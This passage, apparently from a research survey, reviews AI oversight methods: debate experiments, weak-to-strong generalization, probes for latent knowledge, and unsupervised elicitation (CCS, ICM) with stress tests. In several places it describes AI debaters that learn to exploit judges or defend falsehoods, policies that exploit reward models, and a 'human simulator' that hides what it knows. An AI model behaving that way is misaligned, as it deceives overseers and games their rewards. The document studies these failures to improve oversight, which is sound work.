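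The inserted errors also can't reveal every imported mistake, because if the scientific literature is wrong about something, the expert, the AI system and the researchers may all accept the error. The scoring is also partly circular, since DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5 was the challenger in the third round and later scored 87.2% against labels it had helped to revise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits can tune the labels to the challengers' style of reasoning, and they plan a fresh expert check whenever updates have changed more than 5% of verdicts.

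Critiques are riskier when the judge knows less and the critic is assigned an answer to defend. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning a single AI adviser. They assigned the adviser an answer to defend, which was right half of the time. When the adviser argued against a judge's verdict, the judge changed it 75% of the time if it was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right. In Huang and colleagues' audit, where the AI systems were meant to give the right answer and the experts could examine their evidence, only 17% of right verdicts were changed to wrong ones.

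The figures for the adviser imply a minimum standard for a critic. If c is the share of its challenges that are right, challenges improve the judges' accuracy only when

0.75c > 0.51(1 − c)

which means that c must be above about 40%. A critic can fall below this either because it is weak or because training has taught it to win arguments regardless of the truth.

### Two models and one judge

In *debate*, two equally capable models defend different answers to a question and criticise each other's, and a person decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do.

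In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge first reads the question and two possible answers, and gives each a probability. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns to reply. The judge can ask questions after each round, and ends the debate by giving a final probability. The scores are

- debater's score = log₂( final probability the judge gives to the debater's answer )
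- judge's score = log₂( final probability of the correct answer ) − 0.05 × extra rounds

If the judge's confidence in one answer rises from 50% to 80%, the score of the debater defending it rises from −1 to −0.32, and the opponent's falls from −1 to −2.32. These scores depend only on the judge's verdict, so a developer could use them to train models without knowing the true answer.

The method relies on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Someone defending a false answer has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can recognise. If that is true, a model's best strategy for winning is to defend true claims whenever it can.

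The original proposal also addresses the errors that accumulate when a judge checks every step. In Dunn's description, the opponent picks the weakest step in an argument, the first debater explains that step, and the opponent then picks the weakest part of the explanation. If each explanation has ten parts, three such choices narrow an argument of 1,000 parts to one, so the judge needs to give only one verdict, on something simple.

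Debate can expose a flawed argument only if the opponent knows where the flaw is. If one of ten steps is false and the opponent has to guess which, they will guess wrong nine times in ten. A debater could therefore defend a wrong answer with an argument so complicated that neither side can find the mistake. Michael and colleagues accept that some debates may end in a stalemate for this reason, and hope the judge would at least remain uncertain.

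### Debates about stories

In the first human experiments, reading arguments and counter-arguments had no significant effect on judges' accuracy (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates on the hard QuALITY questions. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. On average, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who was assigned the right answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning an adviser.

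When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate, using a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

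These judges lacked information that the debaters could supply through confirmed quotations, which nobody could fake. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The experiments therefore show that debate can correct errors caused by missing evidence. They are less informative about misconceptions, because the judges had no prior opinions about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories.

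### Debates about people's beliefs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested judges who already had opinions on the topic. Rahman and colleagues chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o debated using relevant scientific sources, which they had to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after the debates, but barely changed with a single adviser (61.4% to 60.0%).

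Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was less than 5 points and not statistically significant. The sceptics improved by about 7 points after debates, as the others did, but they also improved after hearing a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

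| Questions | Debaters | Accuracy before debate or without help | After a single adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (2023) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories (2023) | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Stories (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 (2025) | GPT-4o | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | 49% | 58% |

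In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, the rise in judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but the final figure itself could be chance. About 90 people judged these debates, and if they had all guessed at random, they could quite easily have got 57.6% right. The judges who questioned a single adviser were more accurate to begin with, at 51.3%, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could also be chance.

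Several other results were null. When judges read one debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, they were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Discussing the debate afterwards in small groups left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2% compared with 63.0%. Majority votes helped more, but only because they combined verdicts that the debate had already improved.

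AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who has tested debate with people can't assume that it will work with an AI judge, or vice versa.

### Persuasion on both sides

Critics object that a skilled debater can persuade a judge of either answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

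Supporters reply that both debaters can use the same tricks, so if the effects cancel, the outcome still depends on the truth. Khan and colleagues' results with AI judges support this. As debaters became more persuasive, those defending right answers gained more than those defending wrong ones, and the judges' accuracy rose. When there was only a single adviser, a more persuasive one made the judges less accurate.

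The strength of this reply depends on how much of an advantage the truth has. Write a judge's odds of choosing the right answer as

log odds = truth's advantage + persuasion for the right answer − persuasion for the wrong answer

An 8.6-point shift from 50% equals about 0.35 on this scale. If judges are right 88% of the time when both sides are equally persuasive, the truth's advantage is 1.99, and giving the wrong side an extra 0.35 lowers accuracy only to 84%. If they are right 57.6% of the time, the advantage is 0.31, and the same extra 0.35 lowers accuracy to 49%. When the true answer sounds absurd to most people, the advantage may be negative, in which case judges would be right less than half the time even with equally skilled debaters.

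Judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates suggest that better debaters could make verdicts either more or less accurate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a failure that better debaters could correct. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and better debaters might exploit such intuitions more.

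Khan and colleagues also used models that earlier training had made more inclined to be honest, and they selected persuasive arguments rather than training the debaters to produce them. Later work has trained debaters directly, though with AI judges. Carro and colleagues report that in one such study, training raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Debate can remove exploitable errors that an opponent can expose in terms the judge accepts, but training still rewards an error that survives the opponent's best reply.

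### Predicting careful verdicts

Expert audits and long debates cost too much to use on every answer. A developer can stretch a few careful verdicts by training a model to estimate

P( careful verdict | question, answer, quick verdicts, time taken, confidence )

Raters give quick verdicts on every answer, experts give careful ones on a sample, and the model learns how the two differ. Its predictions of the experts' verdicts then serve as training labels for the answers no expert has checked.

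Suppose three quick raters judge each of the 1,000 example claims, and an expert who is always right checks 100 chosen at random. About ten of the 100 will involve a misconception, and the majority of the quick raters will be wrong on nearly all of them. If the ten share something recognisable, such as being about the human body, the model can learn that quick verdicts on that subject are often wrong, and correct many of the other 90 misconceptions as well. Otherwise, the expert's verdicts correct only the claims the expert checked.

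Raters' confidence can help the model identify which quick verdicts are reliable. In one of Khan and colleagues' debate settings, keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who had read debates were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. A shared misconception can also make people confident, so the model needs some careful verdicts on claims where every quick rater was sure.

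There is little direct evidence on predicting slow human judgements. Huang and colleagues tested a more drastic approach, replacing the expert auditor with an AI system. In every pairing of auditor and audited system, the audited labels were more accurate on the hidden tests than the audited system's own labels. But an AI auditor of this kind can only choose between the explanations it is given, and they found that progress depended on challengers who brought in new evidence.

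Their audit also shows that the amount of careful checking can shrink over time. Experts judged 621 claims at the start, but only 361, 247 and 182 in the three audit rounds, which together took about a third of their total time. Checking a random three-quarters of the disputes would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as good as checking them all, while checking a quarter would have given 76.2%.

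A policy can learn to exploit a reward model even if the model was trained to predict careful verdicts, so experts need to keep judging samples of the policy's new answers.

### A budget for verdicts

Suppose a developer has a large supply of claims like the 1,000 and can buy either of two kinds of verdict:

| | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Time per verdict | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Random error (e) | 20% | 5% |
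| Shared error (claims on which most judges are wrong) | 10% | 2% |

Angluin and Laird's formula can limit how often a model trained on either kind departs from the answer that those judges usually give. For a list of 1,000 possible rules, one of which always gives the usual answer, and 95% certainty, the limit after m verdicts is

departure from the usual answer < 4.6 / ( (1 − 2e) √m )

Adding the shared error gives a limit on how often the model is wrong:

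| Budget | Quick verdicts | Limit on the model's error | Careful verdicts | Limit on the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 6,000 | 10% + 9.9% = 19.9% | 300 | 2% + 29.5% = 31.5% |
| 600 hours | 36,000 | 10% + 4.0% = 14.0% | 1,800 | 2% + 12.1% = 14.1% |
| 6,000 hours | 360,000 | 10% + 1.3% = 11.3% | 18,000 | 2% + 3.8% = 5.8% |

Quick verdicts give the better guarantee up to about 600 hours, because 300 careful verdicts are too few to learn from. Beyond that, most of the quick plan's remaining error is shared, and more quick verdicts cannot bring the limit below 10%.

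These are worst-case limits, so the switch to careful verdicts should come at a smaller budget if the learner does better. If the model departs from the usual answer only half as often as the formula allows, careful verdicts are better once the budget reaches about 150 hours. But if careful judges hold the same misconceptions as quick ones, so that their shared error is also 10%, the quick plan is better at every budget. The extra 19 minutes then remove only random error, which more quick verdicts would remove in less time.

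A developer with 600 hours can collect both quick and careful verdicts. Spending 60 of those hours on 180 careful verdicts, on randomly chosen claims kept out of training, raises the quick plan's limit only from 14.0% to 14.3%. The developer could then compare the model's answers with those verdicts to estimate how often it disagrees with careful judges, to within about three percentage points, and to see which subjects they disagree on.

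## Using what the model already knows

Verdicts don't have to teach a language model an answer it has already learned. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training text probably included both the claim that people use a tenth of their brains and explanations of why it is false. Further training then only has to get the model to report what it has learned, which researchers call *elicitation*. Faulty verdicts may be good enough for this, and some methods use no verdicts.

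Suppose pretraining has taught a model two ways to answer the 1,000 claims, giving the true answer or giving the usual human answer. The model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth and treats each verdict as 80% reliable. Verdicts on ordinary claims don't change these odds, because the true answer and the usual human answer are the same. Each verdict on a misconception multiplies or divides the odds by 4, and nine in ten of these verdicts count against the truth. The initial preference is typically gone after about 62 verdicts on randomly chosen claims. A preference of a million to one would take about 125 verdicts to disappear.

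Training on a few faulty judgements may therefore get a model to give the correct answers it already knows, while training on thousands may teach it to repeat the raters' mistakes instead. Researchers have tried making strong models resist a weaker judge's mistakes, training only on questions that people can judge reliably, and training without judgements at all.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

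*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2023 study from OpenAI, used small models in place of human judges:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on these labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

The researchers then calculated

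performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same measure. In one experiment, an old image classifier labelled photographs and was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model reached 64.2% with those labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%, of the gap. Another student recovered 57.8% but was right only 60.7% of the time, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. A high share of the gap can simply mean that there was little to recover.

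The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

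The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, although they were not trained to. Results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, training the student as a reward model.

The researchers improved the results on language questions by mixing the student's own opinion into the labels:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's current answer

The student's answer counts as 1 for true or 0 for false. Suppose the teacher gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, the student thinks it false, and α is 0.75, the highest value in the study. The target is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so training favours "false". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, mixing in the student's answer raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, and it would also reinforce the student's own misconceptions.

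### Why a student can outgrow its teacher

One explanation for a student outperforming its teacher is that they know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% when trained by a teacher with 70%. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both can answer 45, only the teacher can answer 25, and only the student can answer 15. Together they can answer 85, so the student could answer 75 if it learned from the teacher without forgetting what it already knew.

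The student can also average out the teacher's inconsistencies. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, tie the student's expected gain to its *misfit*, meaning how far its outputs end up from the teacher's. For squared errors, if the student's departures from the teacher are unrelated to its remaining errors, then

student's error = teacher's error − average of (student − teacher)²

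Suppose again that the chance of rain is 70%. A teacher that predicts 60% on half of such days and 80% on the other half, for no good reason, has an average squared error of 0.01. A student that always predicts 70% differs from the teacher by the same 0.01, so its own error is zero. But if the teacher always predicts 80%, a student that matches it has no misfit and gains nothing. Disagreeing with the teacher doesn't help in itself, since a student that departed from it at random would only add errors.

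Other theories describe how the student avoids fitting the teacher's noise. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in simplified networks, the student's error can be proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold would cut the student's a hundredfold. It also finds conditions in which the student improves less, or not at all. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that in linear regression, a student with limited training can filter out some of the teacher's noise.

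*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations by whether they assume a student with more capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stops early. Its question is whether a student could improve on its teacher without any of these.

Stopping early matters because the gain may not last. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that when data are plentiful, the student first corrects the teacher's labels but can get worse with further training. The OpenAI researchers found in practice that when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On language questions, stopping when accuracy against the correct answers was highest would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap.

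### When the student copies the errors

A student is more likely to copy errors that it finds easy to predict. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed less often with the teacher's mistakes, perhaps because the quirks of a small model are hard for another model to reproduce. Human mistakes may be much easier to reproduce, because a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people say. The researchers list this among the main differences between their experiment and the real problem. They also note that human writing contained good answers to their test questions, so eliciting knowledge that no person has written down may be harder.

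Copying also depends on the student's training examples. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider a teacher that tells cows from camels partly by the background, since cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, the student always outperforms the teacher, given enough labels, if pictures with unusual backgrounds make up the same share of the teacher's training data and the student's. If the shares differ, the student's gain over the teacher tends to fall by an amount proportional to the square of the difference, and may vanish even with unlimited labels. A change from 5% to 50% therefore reduces the gain about nine times as much as a change from 5% to 20%.

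A developer would create such a mismatch by collecting verdicts on everyday questions and then applying the model to unusual ones. Liu and colleagues had some success correcting this kind of mismatch on image tasks by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about.

Another possible repair is to discard doubtful labels. The OpenAI researchers kept only the labels their teacher was most confident in, which helped when about 60% of all the teacher's labels were right but not when 70% to 80% were. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead learns which of the teacher's labels to trust and trains the student only on those. It reports that students did nearly as well as if they had been trained on correct answers in general knowledge, mathematics and chess, and that results improved further when each student became the next teacher. With human judges, the filter would have to detect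 misconceptions that the judges hold confidently.

### From easy questions to hard ones

*Easy-to-hard* training uses only questions that people can judge reliably, on the assumption that what the model learns will also produce right answers to hard ones. The human simulator in the SmartVault example would violate this assumption.

The chess experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* give a reason for caution. The researchers trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, using upper rating cutoffs from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language questions, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples generally still helped.

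Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal activity still reveals the right answer when its output is wrong. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. On addition questions, for example, a model that sees "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47.

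They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score for how likely an answer is to be true. They trained it only on Alice's questions and tested it on Bob's. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, the floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions.

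| Training questions | Test questions | Floor | Best probe | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, all | Bob, all | 0.53 | about 0.85 | 0.89 | 89% |
| Alice, easiest quarter | Bob, hardest quarter | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 75% |

The reported 89% is therefore a share of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, not the probe's accuracy. Unlike the 75%, it also involves no step from easy to hard questions. The results behind the 75% were uneven, at 92% for product review sentiment and 40% for science questions. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) found similar behaviour in a different type of network.

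A model processes a question in a series of layers, and the result depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, but some in later layers matched the model's wrong output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe worked nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. They could choose this layer without using any of Bob's questions.

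Probe scores were also enough to detect Bob's influence without finding the right answer. A program learned the usual pattern of scores from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These models made a convenient test because their training included correct answers to Alice's hard questions and a clear cue for when to be wrong. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead use the same mechanism for every question, one that fails only on questions people can't check. A human simulator would be one example. It might contain no separate record of the truth for a probe to find, and its internal activity might look normal when it was wrong.

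### Looking for consistency

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, in 2022 as a way to find a truth probe without labelled answers. It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. The program turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's internal activity for both. It subtracts the average activity for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then searches for a probe with a low value of

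loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the probe gives to the two statements. The first term requires them to add up to one. The second requires confidence, because otherwise a probe could answer 50% every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25.

Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Mallen and colleagues used some labelled examples to decide. In their hardest test, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Because CCS trains without labels, they could also train it on all the questions, including those people can't judge, but it then recovered only 15%.

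### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose a more demanding test of consistency, *internal coherence maximisation*, or ICM. It looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. The score is

score = α × Σ log P( label | question, all the other labels ) − number of contradictions

Here α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50. If the model can predict each of four labels with 90% confidence from the other three, the sum is 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. With 60% confidence it is −2.04, which is worse. Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the method needs simple rules to prevent this, such as a rule that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

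Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program builds one up:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one that scores best.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, accept it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks over time.
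5. Repeat, returning to old labels as well as adding new ones.

Accepting some bad changes early lets the program recover from a poor start. With the settings in the paper, it accepts a 2-point fall 82% of the time at the first step and 21% at the thousandth. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama models. The answer key came from existing benchmarks, and an AI model also checked the steps of the maths solutions. For chatbot replies, the key was the majority view of four people.

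| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 65.5% (one person's label each) | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

In the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that its human judges lacked. The result most relevant to misconceptions is on TruthfulQA, where the model labelled most popular falsehoods as false without any verdicts. These misconceptions are well known, though, and a model can learn the corrections from online text. The researchers couldn't check whether the test questions were in Llama's training data, but they note that Llama scored only about 60% without the method's training.

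In the chatbot result, a model trained on ICM labels predicted the view of four people better than a model trained on one person's labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ICM may just have removed individual mistakes.

ICM fails if the concept isn't already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing indicated that the preference was about the sun.

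### Against production human labels

The same researchers, most of them at Anthropic, also compared ICM with the human labels the company uses in its products. They trained two reward models on 5,000 pairs of replies, one with ICM labels and one with human labels, and used each to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A larger reward model then scored both chatbots. They did equally well on average, but the ICM chatbot scored higher on conversation and safety and lower on mathematics and programming.

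That comparison relies on another reward model's scores. When Wen and colleagues tested the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on human labels was better on average. It was right 66% of the time on two difficult sets of questions, where most reward models in the study scored close to chance. However, a version trained on only 512 human labels did worse than the ICM model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. ICM therefore looks most useful when good labels are scarce. Careful human labels can still teach a model things it wouldn't learn without them.

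### Popular beliefs are consistent too

Neither CCS nor ICM tests for truth directly, so a shared misconception can pass both. Someone who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will say "yes" to the claim and "no" to its negation. A probe whose output matches what most people believe can therefore have a CCS loss of zero.

ICM also requires labels to predict each other, but popular beliefs can do that too. Suppose that, for the list of 1,000 claims, a model can predict each true label from the other true labels with 95% confidence, and each popular label from the other popular labels with 97% confidence. The logarithms sum to −51 for the true labels and −30 for the popular ones. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the popular labels score higher. If the percentages were swapped, the true labels would score higher. Peer prediction has a similar weakness.

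The outcome depends on which concept is more *salient*, meaning more prominent in the model's internal activity or easier for it to apply. Truth was salient enough on TruthfulQA. The concern raised in the OpenAI study about students that predict human opinion too easily also applies here, even though no person supplies a label.

### Three stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that most tests of these methods have been too easy. The usual datasets have no feature more prominent than truth, similar numbers of true and false claims, and only questions with definite answers. The researchers removed each of these advantages in turn.

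The experiments used Llama 3.1 models without any chatbot training. The methods included CCS, a second, related probe that looks for the largest difference between opposite statements, and a third probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. ICM was replaced with a procedure that takes less compute, which repeatedly shows the model its own previous labels and asks it to label the examples again. An earlier comparison had found the two about equally accurate.

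**Prominent features.** The first test was to identify which of two maths solutions was right. The researchers added a remark that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, so the remark contained no information. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense, so the loss seemed to depend on how prominent the feature was to the model.

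They also used politicians' statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the question was whether a statement was accurate, all the methods except some combined probes produced labels that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. When the question was about political leaning, every method's labels matched the leaning, so a developer who had tried only that question would have concluded that the methods followed instructions.

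**Unbalanced data.** CCS subtracts the average activity for each ending, "Yes" or "No". If every training claim is true, every statement ending in "Yes" is true and every one ending in "No" is false, so the subtraction should remove information about truth along with information about the word. As expected, CCS did much worse when all the maths solutions in training were correct. Surprisingly, it did as well as usual, or better, when they were all wrong.

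A more realistic test was to spot malicious computer commands among mostly harmless ones, with training examples that were 99% or 100% safe. The probe trained on comparing numbers used none of these examples, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama model, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67.

**Questions without an answer.** The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured

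relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

with both groups counted equally. This is 50% if the two groups' scores look the same. If they have the same average but the maths scores are spread three times as widely, it is 4.5 / 5, or 90%. Every method scored below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. A developer who trusted only confident answers would have kept many opinions as though they were facts.

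No method did reliably well in any of the three tests. Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM, any weak-to-strong training, or any method that retrains the model, so those might do better. The mix of mathematics and politics is also artificial, and some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart. On the other hand, the researchers used correct answers, which a developer might not have, to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

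### What combining methods repaired

Canavan and colleagues hoped to use easy questions to guide an unsupervised method towards truth. They trained one probe to be correct on easy questions and consistent on hard ones. They also combined up to 256 probes, in case one had learned to track truth even though truth wasn't the most prominent feature. Some combinations gave more weight to probes that did well on easy questions, and others to the consensus.

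Combining methods helped in some cases. On the politicians' statements, only the combined probes produced labels that matched accuracy more closely than they matched political leaning. But combining did not generally solve the problem of prominent features, and the methods were still overconfident about opinions. On the malicious commands, the combined methods did worse than the simple probe trained on easy statements, probably because they also used the unbalanced data.

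Easy questions can't distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks popular belief, but a few careful judgements on claims where the two disagree might. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time judges three unrelated claims of this kind. If the expert agrees with the same probe each time, the odds that this probe is the one tracking the truth are 19³, or about 6,900 to 1. This works only if one of the probes does track the truth and the expert doesn't share the popular belief.
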